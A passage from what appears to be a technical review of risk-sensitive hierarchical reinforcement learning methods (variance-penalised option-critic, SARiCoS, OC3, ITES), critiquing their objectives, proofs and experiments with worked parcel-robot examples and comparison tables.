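The best setting raised the average score in every game, although the gain in Q\*bert was only about one standard error. The effect on the spread was less regular. In Ms. Pacman, ψ = 0.05 and ψ = 0.25 both gave a larger standard deviation than no penalty. In Q\*bert, ψ = 0.25 gave a small spread but a very poor score of 298. The standard deviations measure variation between plays of the same game, so they do not show how much the results would change if training were repeated.

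Random starts explain the Atari results less well, because a game normally begins from much the same screen every time. In the 2021 journal version, Jain and colleagues also test on a continuous puddle world and again report lower variance.

The 2018 paper suggests extending the penalty to every state and skill in the trajectory, and letting the manager choose skills by controllability. Both changes would address the weakness in the parcel example.

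### A penalty on the whole return

In 2019, Jain and Precup replaced the first-step error with the variance σ of the return from a state and skill to the end of the run. The objective is the expectation of Q − ψσ, and they estimate σ with the recursion for squared TD errors. (Their proof also averages the TD error over next states, but their algorithm uses the sampled error, for which the recursion is correct.)

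This penalty affects all three parts of the system:

- A skill's policy shifts towards actions with a higher value of Q − ψσ.
- The manager shifts towards skills with a higher value of Q − ψσ.
- A stopping rule becomes more likely to end a skill if the skill's variance is above the average of what the manager would choose.

For example, suppose continuing the corridor skill is worth 2 more than returning control to the manager, but its variance is 30 higher. With ψ = 0.1, the advantage of continuing is 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1, so training makes the skill more likely to stop. The ordinary option-critic would make it less likely to stop.

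Each decision thus takes into account the variance of everything after it, including other skills. But the updates do not quite follow the stated objective. Suppose the pick-up is equally likely to leave the robot with either of two parcels. The first always earns €50. For the second, the manager can choose a hand-over that always earns €90 or one that always earns €50.

| Hand-over for the second parcel | Mean return | Variance from the start | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
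|---|---|---|---|
| Earns €90 | €70 | 400 | 30 |
| Earns €50 | €50 | 0 | 50 |

The objective, evaluated at the start, favours the €50 hand-over. But once the robot holds the second parcel, neither hand-over has any remaining variance, so the update favours €90 over €50. The published gradients omit a later choice's effect on earlier squared TD errors. Here, choosing €90 raises the squared TD error at the end of the pick-up from zero to 400.

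This omission may be an advantage, since few operators would want a robot to turn down €40 to make its earnings more even. But because variance is not time-consistent and the updates apply it afresh at each state, training does not minimise the objective's penalised variance, which is measured from the start of the run.

### The best value and the lowest variance

The algorithm has another flaw in how it handles the switch from one skill to the next. It estimates the value of stopping as if the manager will choose the skill with the highest value, but estimates the variance as if the manager will choose the skill with the lowest variance, which may be a different skill.

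Suppose the corridor skill ends at the door from the earlier example, which the robot can go through fast (return 20, variance 101) or slowly (return 5, variance 10). The algorithm combines the higher return, 20, with the lower variance, 10. With ψ = 0.1, this gives a score of 19, although the fast option scores only 9.9 and the slow one 4. The algorithm therefore credits the corridor skill with leading to a state whose score is much higher than any manager could achieve. The variance estimate is also too low unless the manager always chooses the least variable skill. Averaging both quantities over the manager's actual choices would avoid the mismatch.

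Jain and Precup tested their method in a four-rooms environment with a frozen patch of random, zero-mean rewards and a goal worth 50. Over 50 trials with ψ = 0.1, the return had a much smaller standard deviation than with the ordinary option-critic, and the robot took a longer route around the patch. They also trained 25 separate policies and ran 100 trajectories from each starting square for each policy. The penalty lowered the variance of the return, mainly in trajectories starting from squares whose shortest route to the goal crosses the patch. This is the most direct evidence for the method, because it measures the quantity in the objective.

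On two simulated robots, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid Standup, the reported returns vary less across ten training runs. This helps an engineer who cannot train a robot ten times and keep the best policy. But it does not show that a trained policy's returns have low variance. Ten policies could all average €50 per delivery while each one's returns vary widely from one delivery to the next.

Jain and Precup do not prove convergence or set an upper limit on variance. A new manager changes both Q and σ, so the estimates used in training no longer apply. For instance, a corridor skill may have learned to stop at a door where the old manager always drove slowly, but the new manager may drive fast there.

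### Keeping a running total in the state

Variance penalties use an estimate of what will happen from now on. Other methods control a quantity that depends on the total over the whole run, so the system has to keep track of what has already happened.

Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016), in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, maximise the probability that the total reward reaches a threshold b within T time steps. Suppose b = 10 and the manager has one skill call left. One skill always earns 1, and another earns 5 or 0 with equal probability. If the robot has already earned 9, the first skill is certain to reach the threshold. If it has earned 6, only the second can. The right choice depends on the reward so far, even if everything else about the robot's situation is the same.

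The solution is to add the accumulated reward w to the state. In the new problem, every step has a reward of 0 except the last, which has a reward of 1 if w is at least the threshold b. The expected total reward then equals the probability of reaching the threshold, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods can maximise it.

The algorithm, SARiCoS, starts with a given set of skills. Each skill has an adjustable parameter that affects how risky it is, such as how hard a footballer kicks the ball while dribbling. SARiCoS trains the manager and the distributions of these parameters, both of which can depend on w. It does not train the stopping rules.

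Mankowitz and colleagues prove that training converges to a local optimum under standard conditions on the step sizes. A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, but it may still have a low probability of success. The method uses the risk criterion as its objective, not as a constraint or penalty, so it does not set a minimum for that probability.

### Taking risks when behind

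Mankowitz and colleagues tested SARiCoS in RoboCup, a simulated football environment, with one striker against a goalkeeper. The striker has 150 time steps and three skills: moving to the ball, shooting and dribbling. It receives small rewards that guide its play, plus a positive reward at each step if its team is winning and a negative one otherwise.

When the team was losing 0–1, the striker kicked the ball hard to advance quickly. It scored in about 74 of 100 episodes and lost the ball to the goalkeeper in 21. When the team was winning 1–0, the striker dribbled slowly, then stood on the ball after reaching the threshold. It scored in about 1 of 100 episodes, lost the ball in 7, and let the clock run out in 90.

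The dribbling skill therefore has no fixed level of risk. How hard the striker kicks depends on the reward so far, which is appropriate for winning a match but makes the skill hard to certify by itself.

When losing, a policy trained to maximise the expected reward scored in fewer than 2 episodes in 100. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, it got stuck collecting the small rewards for dribbling and moving to the ball. The comparison shows that a threshold can overcome badly designed rewards, but it provides little evidence about safety. SARiCoS maximises the fraction of episodes that reach the threshold, but Mankowitz and colleagues report the average reward instead. In the losing scenario, this fraction is probably close to 74%, the share of episodes with a goal, since the small rewards alone were not enough to reach the threshold.

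The operator of a parcel robot could use the same method to maximise the probability of losing at most €100 on a delivery. But, like VaR, this objective gives the robot no reason to avoid further losses once it has lost €101, because the delivery has failed whatever happens next.

### A CVaR constraint on the whole run

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, limit the CVaR of the total loss. Their method, OC3, trains options in a simulator whose physical parameters, such as friction or the mass of the robot, are uncertain. It minimises the average loss subject to

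$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le c_{\text{run}},$$

where L is the discounted loss of the whole run, and both the average and the CVaR cover the uncertain parameters as well as chance events.

As in the method of Chow and Ghavamzadeh, a multiplier λ turns the constraint into an adjustable penalty. For a given threshold ν, the training loss of a run is

$$L+\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}(L-\nu)^+.$$

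To calculate the second term, OC3 adds a number x to the state. It starts at ν, and each loss reduces it. When the run ends with x below zero, the system adds λ/ε times the shortfall to the loss. (With discounting, x is also divided by γ at each step to keep it in current terms.)

Suppose ν = €60, ε = 10% and λ = 0.2. The robot scuffs a parcel, which costs €10 and leaves x = 50, and later has a collision, which costs €100 and leaves x = −50. The extra charge is 0.2 × 50/0.1 = €100, so the training loss for this delivery is €110 + €100 = €210. Once x is below zero, every further euro of loss counts as 1 + 0.2/0.1 = €3. OC3 therefore gives the robot more reason to be careful after a bad start, unlike the threshold in SARiCoS, which gives it less reason.

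The training loop repeats these steps:

1. Run the current system many times, keeping track of x.
2. Use the training losses to update the value estimates.
3. Adjust the skills' policies, their stopping rules and the manager to reduce the expected training loss.
4. Raise ν if more than a fraction ε of the runs exceed it, and lower it if fewer do, so that it moves towards the VaR.
5. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above the limit, and lower it, but not below zero, if the CVaR is below the limit.

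Fixing the threshold ν at the start of a run also avoids the reversals that occur when a robot recomputes its CVaR partway through. Later training adjusts ν only between runs. During a run, x is the amount of ν left.

### When the uncertain parameters stay the same

Hiraoka and colleagues derive gradient formulas for all three parts of the system. They assume that each state has its own uncertain parameters, independent of those in other states and redrawn at every time step. The simulator then behaves like one with the average transition probabilities, so the formulas for an ordinary option-critic still apply.

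The independence assumption is wrong for many real uncertainties. A robot's mass does not change from one step to the next, and a slippery floor usually stays slippery for the whole delivery. Suppose the floor is slippery with probability 10%, and each of a delivery's ten skill calls loses €10 on a slippery floor and nothing otherwise. If the floor stays the same throughout, 10% of deliveries lose €100, so the CVaR at ε = 10% is €100. If the floor condition is instead drawn independently for each call, the average loss is still €10, but the CVaR is only about €28 because the losses no longer share a cause that makes them coincide.

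Training can avoid this error by drawing one set of parameters for each run, a sampling option that Hiraoka and colleagues mention. The measured losses then have the right distribution, but the value functions in the gradient formulas are no longer exact, because earlier events in the run give information about the parameters that the state does not contain.

### How often OC3 met its limit

Hiraoka and colleagues tested OC3 on three simulated robots: Half-Cheetah, a two-legged walker, and a hopper that must get past a block of ice. Each robot had one version with a continuous distribution of parameters and one in which each parameter took a rare value with probability 10%. They compared OC3 with three other ways to train options: minimising the average loss, minimising the loss under the worst parameters, and minimising the CVaR at ε = 10% while ignoring the average. To make the constraint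 demanding, they set OC3's limit to the best CVaR that any of these three achieved.

OC3 met the limit in 213 of 216 training runs. It had better average performance than the two methods that optimize only for bad cases, and a better CVaR than the method that optimizes only for the average.

In videos, the hopper trained for average performance ran leaning forward. It jumped over the block easily on normal ground but slipped and fell in the rare case of very low friction. The hopper trained with OC3 kept its body upright. On normal ground it hopped onto the block and slid across. On slippery ground it stayed upright by stopping in front of the block, so it did not reach the other side.

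Loss in these tests is the negative of reward, so the limit of −905 for one version of the walker requires an average reward of at least 905 in the worst 10% of runs. This is a reasonable performance target, but reward earned early in a run can offset a later fall.

The method for worst-case parameters comes from a 2018 paper on robust options by Daniel Mankowitz and others. As Hiraoka and colleagues describe it, the method minimises the expected loss under the worst parameter values, however unlikely, and can produce very cautious skills. It still averages over chance events, so it does not control rare bad luck. A limit on this expected loss that held from every starting state would still add up across calls, whichever skills the manager chose, but the method lowers the loss and does not guarantee such a limit.

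### Why OC3's skills depend on their manager

In OC3, the skills' policies and stopping rules depend on x, and therefore on the robot's losses in earlier calls. The doorway skill might drive quickly when x is €60 and slowly when it is €5, so testing the skill at one value of x does not show how it behaves at another.

The acceptable risk per call also depends on how many calls the manager makes. Suppose the original manager uses three doorways per delivery, the trained skill has a 1% chance of collision at each, and each collision costs €100. If collisions are independent, about 3% of deliveries have at least one. At ε = 10%, all these losses are in the tail, so the CVaR is 3 × 0.01 × 100/0.1 = €30, which exactly meets a limit of €30. If a new manager takes a route with ten doorways, the skill behaves the same at each one, but 9.6% of deliveries have at least one collision and the CVaR rises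 to €100.

If the new system retains x between calls, the skill can slow down after a collision. In this example, slowing down would come too late for the many deliveries with a single collision. If the system resets x to €60 at the start of every call, the skill will always act as if nothing had gone wrong. It may then take at every door a risk that was acceptable only once per delivery.

Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the learned skills would be useful in other domains, but they tested the skills only with the manager that OC3 trained. When they drew the environment's parameters uniformly from a wide range, OC3 performed better than the options trained for average performance. This is evidence that the complete system tolerates unfamiliar physics, but the tests don't show how the skills would perform under another manager.

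The reviewers of *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, which NeurIPS accepted, agreed in their published comments (NeurIPS, 2019) that it added little to the earlier method of Chow and Ghavamzadeh. One questioned the independence assumption and pointed out that a single draw of the parameters could apply to the whole run. Another asked why the tests did not include a CVaR method without options, especially for Half-Cheetah and the walker, which have no obvious division into subtasks.

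The same reviewer asked why one could not use the ordinary option-critic once x is in the state. The running loss and the multiplier control the risk of the run, and would also do so for a single policy without skills. Dividing the policy into options does not extend the guarantee to each option.

### A cost limit for each episode

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, June 2026) presents ITES, a method that uses subgoals instead of options. Every k steps, the manager chooses a nearby position as a subgoal, and a low-level controller tries to reach it. ITES sets a limit d on the expected total cost of an episode, where each step in an unsafe state costs 1.

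ITES addresses safety at both levels. For the manager, one neural network predicts whether a subgoal is safe, and another estimates the cost over the rest of the episode if the manager chooses it. Predicting subgoal safety alone was not enough, because a safe subgoal may lie behind an obstacle. The manager's training adds a fixed penalty for unsafe subgoals and a multiplier λ, which rises when the estimated future cost exceeds d. ITES therefore looks further ahead than Probabilistic Option Shielding, which considers only the next skill.

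ITES uses a learned model of the environment to predict where the controller's actions will lead over the next few steps. It picks one of these states at random and adds a fixed penalty if the state looks unsafe. On average, the penalty depends only on the fraction of states along the path that look safe. A path with one unsafe state in nine counts as about 89% safe, even if that state is certain to cause a collision.

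The multiplier's condition is also looser than a limit on the whole episode. It compares d with the cost still to come, regardless of the cost so far. If d = 25 and the robot has already incurred 20, the condition still allows another 25. A limit on the expected cost from the first state would cover the whole episode, but training applies the same condition to states throughout the episode. If it averages over them, expected costs of 40 from the start and 10 from halfway average to the limit of 25. The estimated cost is also discounted, unlike the cost reported in the experiments.

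Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on two mazes with a simulated four-legged robot and on a robot arm that pushes an object.

| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Average cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 500 | 25 | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 88% |
| W-shaped maze | 500 | 200 | 183 ± 16.5 | 35% |
| Pushing | 100 | 25 | 12.8 ± 0.9 | 42% |

The average cost was within the limit in every task. In the W-shaped maze, however, the limit allows the robot to spend up to 40% of the episode in unsafe states, so a robot can meet it without being safe in the everyday sense. Most methods without a hierarchy almost never succeeded, and several of them kept their costs low by hardly moving.

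Gorbov and colleagues say that ITES consistently met the cost limit of 25 across its five random seeds, but if 17.3 is the standard deviation across seeds in the C-shaped maze, at least one of the five trained systems must have had an average cost above the limit. Five non-negative costs that average 15.2, with none above 25, cannot have a standard deviation above 13.7.

Their most useful experiment for judging limits on single skills removes one level of safety at a time. In the C-shaped maze, using safety only in the controller led to a much higher cost than the full method. Costs were more variable with safety only in the manager, because the robot could enter unsafe areas on its way to a safe subgoal. So a short-range penalty on low-level behaviour helped but could not replace a manager that took future cost into account.

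Some of the controller's training should still be useful with a new manager. Its penalty covers only the few steps towards a subgoal, so it may still avoid nearby hazards if the new manager chooses similar subgoals. The limit d does not carry over, because a new manager may choose longer or more dangerous routes. ITES also has no theorem that guarantees the limit for the original manager.

### The methods compared

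The table lists what each method controls and what remains if an engineer keeps the trained skills but replaces the manager.

| Method | Quantity and horizon | Parts trained for risk | Form | What is proved | With a new manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Option-Critic, Jain and colleagues | Squared TD error at the first state and skill | Skill policies | Penalty with fixed weight | A gradient for an averaged TD error, which is zero for exact values | No bound on the run, as before |
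| Constrained return variance, Jain and Precup | Variance of the return to the end of the run | Skill policies, stopping rules, manager | Penalty with fixed weight | A variance recursion; the gradients omit some effects of later choices | Variance estimates no longer apply |
| SARiCoS, Mankowitz and colleagues | Probability that the run's total reward reaches a threshold | Manager and one risk parameter per skill | Objective to maximise | Convergence to a local optimum | Probability of success may change |
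| OC3, Hiraoka and colleagues | CVaR of the run's total loss | Skill policies, stopping rules, manager | Constraint with adjustable multiplier | Gradients, if uncertain parameters are independent across states and steps | CVaR needs a new test, and skills still need the running loss |
| ITES, Gorbov and colleagues | Expected cost of the episode, plus predicted safety over a few steps | Manager and low-level controller | Constraint with adjustable multiplier for the manager, fixed penalties at both levels | No guarantee that the limit holds | Avoidance of nearby hazards may remain, but the cost limit does not |
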